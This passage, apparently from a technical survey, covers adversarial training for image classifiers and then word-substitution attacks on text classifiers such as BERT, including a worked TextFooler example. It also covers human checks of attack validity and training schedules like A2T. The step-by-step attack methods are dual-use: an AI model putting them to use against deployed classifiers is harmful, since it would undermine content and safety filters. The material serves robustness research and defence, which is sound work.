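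| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 54.55% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD training | 87.49% | 55.81% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 57.15% | 51.88% |
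| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 82.78% | 58.47% | 50.89% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 58.22% | 51.76% |

On CIFAR-10, MART lost almost five points of clean accuracy compared with PGD training and was not measurably more robust under AutoAttack, although it scored higher under ten-step PGD. It did better with the wide network on Tiny-ImageNet, where it gained 1.1 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy.

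RAAT grew out of an experiment on images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues selected training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images, or leaving them unaltered, hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images instead sharply reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues call this surprising. Some earlier researchers had given images near the boundary more weight in training because they considered them critical, while others had reduced their weight or weakened the attack on them.

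RAAT therefore uses a smaller budget for images near the boundary. It also adds a penalty for each training image, meant to make the network's output change steadily as the image changes instead of staying fixed until it suddenly flips.

1. Make two versions of the image with ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or flipping.
2. Attack each version.
3. Blend the two attacked versions into one image.
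4. Penalise the network if its output on the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training forces the network to treat visibly different inputs as identical, which makes its decision boundary needlessly complicated. The results are consistent with this, but the improvement is small. With ResNet-18, RAAT beats PGD training by 0.8 points on clean images and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* reports 93.02% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, so RAAT's clean accuracy is still more than nine points lower. With the wide network, clean accuracy is essentially unchanged, and TRADES is slightly more robust than RAAT.

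### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

A developer can combine the outputs of two networks instead of training one to be both accurate on clean images and robust to attack. For example, a mixture could give two-thirds of the weight to a robust network's probabilities and one-third to an ordinary network's. When the robust network is unsure about a clean image, the mixture can still choose the correct label if the ordinary network gives that label a high probability. If an attack causes the ordinary network to give a wrong label a probability of 1, the mixture is still correct as long as the robust network's probability for the correct label exceeds its probability for that wrong label by more than 0.5.

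The method works only if the robust network is confident when it is right, but robust networks often aren't. MixedNUTS (Bai et al., 2024) therefore rescales the robust network's scores before mixing, which gives its more confident predictions more weight and requires no further training of either network.

RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is about 4.3 points below the best ordinary network's, the smallest such gap among the 98 robust networks in that category of *VanillaBench*. The 2023 record network, a single WideResNet-70-16, had one point higher robust accuracy but two points lower clean accuracy.

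Mixing doesn't seem necessary for such results, though. Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer later did better on both measures without a second network.

### Adversarial images that improve clean accuracy

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when that is its main purpose. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains on adversarial images as well as clean ones and depends on a change to batch normalisation.

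During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the average of each signal over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running estimates of both for use on new images. Adversarial images produce different statistics from clean ones. If a signal averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial images, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 2, and subtracting 2 leaves the clean images centred on $-1$ and the adversarial ones on $+1$. At test time, the stored average of about 2 would be wrong for clean images, which average 1.

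AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares all its other weights. Each update works as follows.

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Run the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial ones through the auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains. The network then classifies every image using only statistics from clean images.

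AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points. The gains were larger on three harder test sets: 6.5 points on images with noise, blur and similar damage (ImageNet-C), 7.0 points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them (ImageNet-A), and 4.8 points on images with altered textures (Stylized-ImageNet). With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra data, a record at the time. Xie and colleagues found that larger networks benefited more.

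AdvProp shows that adversarial images contain information that helps a network classify clean ones, and that using the same normalisation layers for both can hide this benefit. It doesn't show that one network can have full clean accuracy and strong robustness at once, because the main normalisation layers are trained only on clean images, and choosing between them and the adversarial set at test time would require knowing whether someone had altered the image.

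The improvement also takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* reports that AdvProp's accuracy dropped severely when its training was cut to 15 passes through the data to match the computation of ordinary training.

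## How word-substitution attacks find an adversarial text

PGD doesn't work directly on words, because a gradient step on a word's embedding generally ends at a point that matches no word. If the attacker rounds to the nearest word, a small step usually returns the original word, and a large one may reach a word with a different meaning. PGD would also change every word at once, and Alzantot and colleagues note that replacing every word with a near neighbour, without regard for syntax, produces sentences that look odd to any reader.

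The gradient can still estimate the effect of a particular replacement. The attacker multiplies the gradient for a word's embedding by the difference between the old and new words' vectors, which is the same straight-line extrapolation as in FGSM. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) tried this on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and its accuracy on IMDB reviews fell to 14.6%. Accuracy fell further, to 3.6%, when they instead went through each review in order and ran the network on every synonym. The difference between two words' vectors is probably too large for the extrapolation to be reliable.

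Most word-substitution attacks therefore work by trial and error. They submit altered texts to the classifier and read the probabilities it returns, so they don't need its weights.

### The size of the search

If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ possible substitutes, every position has $M+1$ options, including the original word. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give the number of altered texts as

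$$(M+1)^N - 1$$

A text in which ten words have eight substitutes each can be altered in $9^{10}-1$ ways, or about 3.5 billion. A computer that classified 1,000 altered texts per second would need about 40 days to try them all, and an eleventh word with eight substitutes would make the search take nine times as long.

Trying each substitution by itself takes only $10\times 8 = 80$ runs. Many attacks therefore change one word at a time and keep each change that helps. This greedy search is fast, but it can miss substitutions that fool the classifier only in combination.

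### The parts of an attack

Yoo and Qi divide an attack into a search method, a source of replacement words, and constraints that reject unsuitable texts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) adds a goal, such as causing any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The toolkit builds 16 published attacks from shared parts, so a researcher can change one part at a time. This is useful because papers often introduce a new search method and new constraints together, so either could explain a higher success rate.

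### TextFooler on a one-line review

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is a greedy attack. One of its targets was BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text and then adapted to classification. In an example from the toolkit's developers, a BERT classifier gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 99% probability of being positive. TextFooler replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier then labels the sentence negative with a probability that rounds to 100%. The intermediate figures and candidate words below are invented to illustrate the attack's steps.

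1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and see how far the probability of "positive" falls. Suppose it falls from 0.99 to 0.55 without "perfect", to 0.93 without "performance" and to 0.97 without "actor". "Perfect" then comes first. TextFooler skips stop words such as "by" and "the".
2. **Fetch neighbours.** Look up the 50 words whose embeddings are closest to that of "perfect", and drop any with a cosine similarity below 0.7. Suppose this leaves "flawless", "spotless", "ideal" and "perfectly".
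3. **Check the part of speech.** "Perfectly" is an adverb, so it goes.
4. **Check the sentence.** Put each remaining word into the review and use a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the whole sentence into a vector. Reject words that move this vector too far. Suppose "ideal" fails.
5. **Run the classifier.** If any remaining word changes the answer, choose the one that keeps the sentence vector closest to the original, and stop. Here that is "spotless".
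6. **Otherwise, continue.** Keep the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and return to step 2 with the next word on the list. The attack fails if the list runs out.

Step 4 is ambiguous because the paper's text describes comparing each candidate sentence with the original, while its pseudocode compares it with the version altered so far. Under the second rule, several small shifts in meaning could add up without any single one failing the check.

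The neighbours in step 2 come from counter-fitted embeddings. In ordinary embeddings, words that appear in similar sentences have similar vectors, so "good" and "bad" can end up close together. Counter-fitting adjusts the trained vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, and it ran the classifier an average of 1,134 times per review. The attack depends heavily on its word ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence check had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%.

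### Ranking by gradient

Ranking by deletion needs one run of the classifier for each word, or 215 for an average IMDB review. Anyone who has the weights can rank all the words at once. Yoo and Qi define the importance of word $x_i$ as

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

where $e_i$ is the word's embedding. The right-hand side adds up the absolute slopes of the loss in all the embedding's coordinates, so a word ranks high if a small change to its vector would change the loss a lot. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for the whole text. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and the score of such a word is the average over its pieces.

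The attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to try replacing first. It still tests the replacements by running the classifier, so it doesn't rely on the gradient to predict the effect of swapping one word for another. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took TextFooler 17,268 seconds when it ranked words by deleting each in turn, and 8,760 seconds when it ranked them by gradient. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, combines gradient ranking with a smaller sentence encoder and took 5,988 seconds. They designed it for adversarial training, where the weights needed to compute the gradient are always available.

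### Other searches and other sources of words

The best-known alternatives to TextFooler change its search, its source of words or both.

| Attack | Search | Source of replacements | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy, ranked by deletion | Counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| Genetic attack | Population of 60 texts | Counter-fitted embeddings | Word distance, fit with context, share of words changed |
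| PWWS | Greedy, ranked by importance and best replacement | WordNet and names | Membership of the synonym list |
| BAE | Greedy, ranked by deletion | BERT, with the word hidden | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | Greedy, ranked by masking | BERT, with the word visible | Antonym list, sentence similarity |
| PSO | Swarm of 60 texts | HowNet | Part of speech |

**The genetic attack** of Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 copies of the text and makes one substitution in each. It picks the word to replace at random, favouring words with many neighbours, rather than ranking words by importance. It then takes up to eight of the word's neighbours, keeps the four that fit the context best according to a language model, and substitutes the one that raises the target label's probability most. In tests reported in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood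 Ensemble* (2020), the language-model filter removed about 65% of candidate words.

Each new generation keeps the best text and fills the other 59 places with "children". A child takes each word at random from one of two parents, then gets one more substitution. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", a child can inherit both. The attack stops after 20 generations if it hasn't found an adversarial text. Applying the same substitution step greedily to a single text succeeded on 52% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97% for the full attack.

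**PWWS**, the attack of Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, choosing the name that occurs most often in texts with other labels. For each word it first finds the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most. It then orders the words by

$$H_i = \phi(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

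where $\Delta P_i$ is the drop from that replacement, $S_i$ is the drop when an unknown-word symbol takes the word's place, and $\phi$ turns the $S$ values into positive weights that sum to 1. A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still have no useful synonym. TextFooler would try it early, while PWWS moves it down the list.

The better order mainly reduces the number of words changed. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, ordering by $S$ alone reduced accuracy to 9.6% and changed 14.4% of the words, while PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8%. Published results for "PWWS" may come from different attacks, because TextAttack's version uses only WordNet, without the name swaps.

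**BAE and BERT-Attack** get their replacements from BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words. These replacements suit the context better than those from a fixed list of synonyms, which might offer "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". But BERT may also propose a word that fits the sentence and reverses its meaning. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "bad" replacing "good" in "the food was good", and relies on the sentence encoder to reject such words.

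BAE can also insert words next to existing ones. With replacements alone, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp to 31%, slightly higher than the 27% under TextFooler. Replacing and inserting at the same position reduced accuracy to 12%.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word while leaving the original word visible. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess, but leaving "cat" visible steers BERT towards related words. Antonyms can still appear, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes them with a dictionary. Because no words are hidden, one pass of BERT supplies candidates for every position. The attack took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic attack.

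*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses **particle swarm optimisation (PSO)** with a swarm of 60 altered texts. The algorithm records the best version of each text so far and the best text overall. In every round, it may copy some words into a text from that text's own best version, then some from the overall best, and may then make a random substitution. Early rounds favour copying from a text's own best version, which keeps the swarm spread out, and later rounds favour the overall best.

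The replacements come from HowNet, a database that describes each sense of a word by basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. On IMDB this gives 13.9 substitutes per word, compared with 3.6 from WordNet. Some substitutes are only loosely related to the original word. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet has more than 60 substitutes, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham".

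The larger choice of words and the stronger search both raised the attack's success rate. Zang and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 17 words. PSO with HowNet succeeded on 91.2% of sentences, compared with 80.9% for PSO with WordNet and 74.8% for a greedy search with HowNet.

These attacks date from 2018 to 2020, but the approach remains standard. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists finding critical words and replacing them with synonyms among the main attacks on text, along with introducing typos and translating a text into another language and back.

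### Whether the meaning survives

All these success rates include any text that passes the attack's automatic checks, but people often disagree with those checks. Morris and colleagues showed judges original and altered texts side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges shown single sentences could tell whether TextFooler had altered them 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

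Jin and colleagues had reported a much better similarity score for TextFooler, 0.91 out of 1 on MR. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar if the sentences share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits, raising the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added the grammar checker, but otherwise left TextFooler's attack on BERT unchanged.

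| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing that limit raised the rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

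The low success rates under strict limits are best read as a lower bound on how often a valid adversarial text exists, and the original rates as inflated by invalid ones. Strict limits also reject some acceptable substitutions, so the low rates don't show that BERT resists about nine in ten attacks that preserve meaning. For example, TextFooler changed BERT's answer on one review by replacing "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film", which arguably means much the same, but the stricter attack found no adversarial text for that review.

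The same study found that the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search when both used the same constraints. TextFooler's higher success rate on SNLI, 95.8% against 70.0% for the genetic attack, had suggested that its search was better. On MR with TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and the greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's advantage is speed. Under its constraints, the greedy search needed 77 runs of the classifier per text, while the genetic search needed 3,226.

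Morris and colleagues attribute TextFooler's higher published success to looser constraints. They give its minimum word similarity as 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack, but Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum as 0.7. Even at 0.7, TextFooler can choose from far more candidates. It considers up to 50 neighbours per word, while the genetic attack considers eight, which a language model then cuts to four.

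### Whether the label survives

An adversarial example must keep its correct label, but not its whole meaning. A negative review, for example, can lose some of its sense and still be clearly negative. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 92.3% of people's answers on altered IMDB reviews matched the original label. Other tests gave lower figures, especially on short texts. The table shows how often people's labels matched the original ones.

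| Attack on BERT | Dataset | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI | 90% | 70% |
| Genetic attack | SST-2 | 90% | 74.5% |
| PWWS | SST-2 | 90% | 66.5% |
| PSO | SST-2 | 90% | 72% |

The differences between the three attacks on SST-2 were not statistically significant, but each attack's sentences were significantly worse than the originals. Results were probably better on IMDB because a long review gives its verdict in many places, so a few odd words don't hide it. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined automatic measures with human judgements, also found that most attacks often produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve the label.

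Loosening an attack's constraints can raise its success rate without producing more valid examples. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's limits, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of sentences for which the attack found a valid adversarial text, which was about 49% before the change and 47% after. Against an LSTM, that share rose from 44% to 54%, so some of the extra successes were valid.

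Automatic similarity scores don't always match human judgments. When BAE inserted words as well as replacing them, its texts scored higher on the sentence encoder's similarity measure, but people found them less natural and identified their sentiment less accurately.

### How a wrong label enters the training set

An invalid adversarial example distorts the test results when an attack is used only to test a classifier. In adversarial training, it also trains the classifier on a wrong label, because the altered text keeps the original's label and normally nobody checks whether that label still fits.

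Jin and colleagues describe a substitution that changes the correct label of an entailment example. The premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", so the correct label is entailment. If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the premise no longer implies the hypothesis, because the kid could be a boy. The correct label is now neutral. A classifier that answers "neutral" is right, but the attack counts the answer as a success, and the pair is added to the training set with the label entailment. Training then penalises the classifier for distinguishing "girl" from "kid".

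Sentiment data has the same problem. TextFooler rewrote "always watchable yet hardly memorable" as "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. The replacement removes the word that made the phrase a criticism, but the new text would still be labeled negative in the training set.

The search is more likely than random synonym replacement to choose a substitution that changes the text's correct label. It selects the substitution that moves the classifier's prediction furthest from the original label, and if the classifier is reasonably accurate, that will often be one that changes the correct label. If weak constraints allow a bad synonym, the search therefore tends to select it.

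Stricter constraints remove many of these errors but leave fewer examples. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts from the 9,595 training sentences in MR, while the version with stricter constraints produced 825. Zang and colleagues checked examples by hand instead. Adding 692 PSO examples to an LSTM's SST-2 training set lowered PSO's success rate by 2.9 percentage points, while adding 692 examples that a person had confirmed as valid lowered it by 4.3 points.

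## Training text classifiers on substituted examples

PGD training generates new adversarial images before each weight update. Few developers train text classifiers this way, because a word-substitution attack has to run the classifier dozens of times on a short sentence and often more than a thousand times on a film review. Developers choose among three schedules for generating the substituted examples.

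| Schedule | When the attack runs | Network it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Once, before the final training run | An earlier network that has finished training |
| Remade each epoch | Before each pass through the data | The network in training, as it stands at that point |
| Remade each batch | Before each weight update | The current network |

To use a fixed set of altered texts, the developer trains a network normally and attacks it to produce them. The developer then adds these texts to the training set with their original labels and trains a second network on the enlarged set.

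### Why a fixed set goes stale

An attack finds weaknesses in one set of weights. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT classifier on IMDB and used TextFooler to alter test reviews until the classifier failed on nearly all of them. They then trained BERT again on the same data with a different random seed. The second network had no defence, but it classified 76.64% of the old adversarial reviews correctly. Its accuracy was only 1.64% when they ran TextFooler against it directly.

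Something similar probably happens within a training run. As the network learns to classify the stored texts, its weights change, and a new attack finds substitutions that the stored texts don't contain. That would explain why the 1,000 reviews stored by Alzantot and colleagues gave no protection.

Stored adversarial examples may become less useful only gradually. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) perturbs word embeddings instead of swapping words, and reports that the perturbations for a given text are similar from one epoch to the next. If the same is true of word substitutions, regenerating them once per epoch would work nearly as well as regenerating them for every batch.

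Memory and time limits usually make it hard to generate new adversarial examples for every batch. Attacking each text once per epoch takes the same number of attacks whether they run all together or batch by batch. But Yoo and Qi point out that most attacks need a second network to check meaning, and TextFooler's sentence encoder can occupy 9 GB of GPU memory. Training BERT already needs much of that memory, so the two don't fit on one GPU. Generating the examples first and training afterwards avoids this problem.

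### Fixed and renewed sets compared

Ivgi and Berant (2021) give the most direct comparison in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. In their renewed schedule, half of every batch consists of texts altered to fool the classifier at its current weights. They used TextFooler's search and a best-first search that can return to an earlier version of the text when a promising line of substitutions stalls. They also tried random synonyms, which need no search. A text counts as robust only if neither search can fool the classifier, with each search allowed to run it up to 2,000 times. These are the results for BERT on IMDB, averaged over three training runs.

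| Added training texts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1 |
| 1 random version of each review | 93.5% | 50.3% | 1.5 |
| 8 random versions | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8.0 |
| 12 random versions | 93.7% | 60.1% | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, fixed set | 93.4% | 49.0% | 56.1 |
| TextFooler, remade each batch | 93.8% | 67.4% | 58.0 |
| Best-first search, fixed set | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60.0 |
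| Best-first search, remade each batch | 94.2% | 78.9% | 270.7 |

With TextFooler, regenerating the substituted examples during training raised robust accuracy by 18 points over using a fixed set. This added little to the total time, because generating the fixed set was already slow. The fixed set did slightly worse than one random version of each review, which took a small fraction of the computation, because its examples targeted weaknesses of an earlier version of the network that training had since changed.

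The gain from renewal seems to come partly from aiming the substitutions at the current weights, not only from giving the network more distinct texts to learn from. Increasing the number of random versions from 8 to 12 per review brought no further improvement and left robust accuracy well below 67.4%.

Renewing the adversarial examples helps much less on short texts. On SST-2, training on a fixed set of TextFooler examples gave 83.5% robust accuracy, and renewing the set gave 84.0%. Under Ivgi and Berant's substitution limits, an average SST-2 sentence has only about 28 possible versions, while an IMDB review has about $10^{64}$. One attack can miss only a few of the 28, so a later attack can add little.

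That may resolve an apparent conflict with *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which reports no significant improvement from remaking examples each epoch. The test used only MR, which also consists of single sentences, and the paper gives no figures for it.

### Filling the gaps with mixup

Instead of renewing a fixed set, Si and colleagues tried to make it cover more of the possible substitutions. They used mixup, which creates training examples between existing ones. It takes two texts, draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and blends both the network's internal representations $h$ and the labels $y$:

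$$\hat h = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j, \qquad \hat y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, blending a positive review with a negative one gives a target that is 70% positive and 30% negative. Either text may be original or adversarial. The blending happens at the network's seventh, ninth or twelfth layer and applies either to every word's representation or only to the vector that represents the whole text.

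The table shows each network's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack generated against that network. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT that was pretrained for longer and on more data.

| Training | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, SST-2 | RoBERTa, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.97% | 1.64% | 5.44% | 6.35% |
| Fixed set | 9.01% | 3.07% | 9.67% | 12.50% |
| Mixup of every word, no adversarial texts | 3.51% | 0.00% | 11.04% | 21.11% |
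| Fixed set and mixup of every word | 13.23% | 4.51% | 13.78% | 51.84% |
| Fixed set and mixup of the whole-text vector | 17.35% | 17.42% | 16.80% | 49.18% |

A later comparison didn't find a benefit for BERT comparable to the large improvement for RoBERTa on IMDB. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested both kinds of training under the same limits on the attacks. On AG News, a set of news items on four topics, training on a fixed set raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6%, and adding mixup gave 37.5%. On IMDB, both gave 19.0%, up from 10.3%. Under TextBugger, another attack, adding mixup gave lower accuracy than the fixed set alone on both datasets.

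Several differences could explain the disagreement. Si and colleagues tuned the mixup settings and the number of adversarial texts, while Li and colleagues mostly kept published settings. Li and colleagues also limited attacks to changing at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review. The IMDB results in the table also come from only 488 reviews.

Mixup could also hinder the attack without removing the weakness. TextFooler selects substitutions by how much they lower the probability of the correct label. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows that when a network is always extremely confident or always extremely unconfident, its probabilities vary too little to guide the search, which can then fail even though adversarial texts exist. The paper argues that this explains some of the robustness gained from adversarial training on text. Mixup trains a network towards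 intermediate probabilities, and the accuracies above don't rule out a similar effect.

### A2T: renewal once per epoch

Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make regular renewal affordable. For a text $x$ with label $y$, and $A(\theta,x,y)$ for the version that the attack produces against weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\,L(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1, so a clean text and an adversarial one count equally. They didn't tune this value. Training goes as follows.

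1. Train for one epoch on clean texts.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack one text after another. Keep the successes and skip the failures, until there are adversarial texts equal to 20% of the training set or no texts are left to attack.
3. Train for one epoch on all the clean texts and the adversarial ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, for three adversarial epochs in total.

Adversarial texts therefore have less total influence than the original texts despite equal weighting, because they make up at most one-sixth of the training data. Their share may be lower late in training. On MR, the attack succeeded on only 13.2% of test sentences against the finished network. At that rate, step 2 would try every training sentence and still produce adversarial texts equal to only about 13% of the training set, short of the 20% target.

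On IMDB reviews, A2T is almost three times as fast as TextFooler. Besides ranking words by gradient, it looks up each word's synonym neighbours in advance and uses a sentence encoder that needs a tenth of the memory. At the measured speeds, one pass over the 20,000 training reviews would take 33 hours with A2T and 96 with TextFooler. Even with A2T, attacking only part of the data saves a meaningful amount of time.

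The reduction in GPU time is less clear on short texts. Formento and colleagues report that generating A2T's examples for MR took more than five times as much GPU time as generating a fixed set with TextFooler. However, A2T generated examples for twice as large a share of the data, and it is designed to generate new ones every epoch.

### Robustness to other word substitutions

Earlier papers had mostly tested a network against the same attack used to train it. Yoo and Qi also tested against four other attacks, using 1,000 test texts for each. The table gives the attack success rates against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training.

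| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

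A2T training greatly reduces the success rate of its own attack on every dataset. It also helps substantially against the other attacks on IMDB and against PSO on Yelp. The other changes are small, and with 1,000 texts, several could be due to chance. TextFooler succeeded slightly more often on Yelp after the training. If the success rates count only reviews that the network classified correctly before the attack, accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to 32% on IMDB, but only from about 7% to 8% on MR.

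This is most likely because A2T is a mild attack. It strictly limits how much a substitution can change a sentence's meaning, so it fools an ordinary BERT on only 20.9% of MR sentences, while TextFooler fools it on 91.6%. A network trained on mild substitutions has had little exposure to drastic ones. Some of TextFooler's successes are also invalid because the substitutions change the sentence's correct label, and a network should not be trained to keep the old label in those cases. The high rates on MR therefore overstate the remaining weakness.

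A2T looks much better in one of Yoo and Qi's tests than in this table. They collected TextFooler reviews that had fooled an ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained network classified 93.96% of them correctly. But new TextFooler attacks on the A2T-trained network succeeded 66.0% of the time. Si and colleagues found that an undefended BERT trained with a different random seed correctly classified about three-quarters of such stored reviews, so most of the 93.96% is probably due to the reviews having been made to fool a different network.

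An independent retest on 500 texts per dataset, with one training run each, was less favourable. On MR, Formento and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy under TextFooler at 13.8% both with and without A2T. On AG News it rose from 30.4% to 41.6%. They also trained on a fixed set of TextFooler examples equal to 10% of the data:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary, under TextFooler | A2T training | Fixed TextFooler set |
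|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 13.8% | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 11.4% | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| BERT, AG News | 30.4% | 41.6% | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa, MR | 12.0% | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 14.2% | 14.0% | 29.2% |

The fixed set won in four of these five cases. It also beat A2T under PWWS in all five, so its advantage doesn't come only from matching the test attack. For short texts, the strength of the training attack seems to matter more than how often the developer reruns it.

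Results also depend on how training uses the adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi observed that A2T training brings BERT's internal vector for an altered text closer to the vector for the original. Formento and colleagues made this an explicit goal by adding a penalty on the distance between the distributions of vectors for clean and adversarial texts, and they trained only the last part of the network. With a fixed set of TextFooler examples, their method raised accuracy on MR under TextFooler to 39.0% for BERT and 54.8% for RoBERTa, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under more thorough searches, BERT's accuracy fell to about 28%, compared with 10% to 16% for ordinary training.

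### Masked-model substitutes, back-translation and random changes

Yoo and Qi also tried A2T-MLM, a variant that takes replacements from BERT's guesses for a hidden word instead of from synonym neighbours. Training with either variant protects mainly against that variant's own attack. On SNLI, A2T-MLM training cut the success of its own attack on BERT from 77.9% to 37.1%, but A2T training cut it only to 76.7%. Neither variant is better overall. For RoBERTa on IMDB, A2T-MLM training reduced TextFooler's success from 95.2% to 72.9%, further than A2T training did (82.4%), but for BERT on Yelp, A2T-MLM training raised TextFooler's success from 55.9% to 67.7%.

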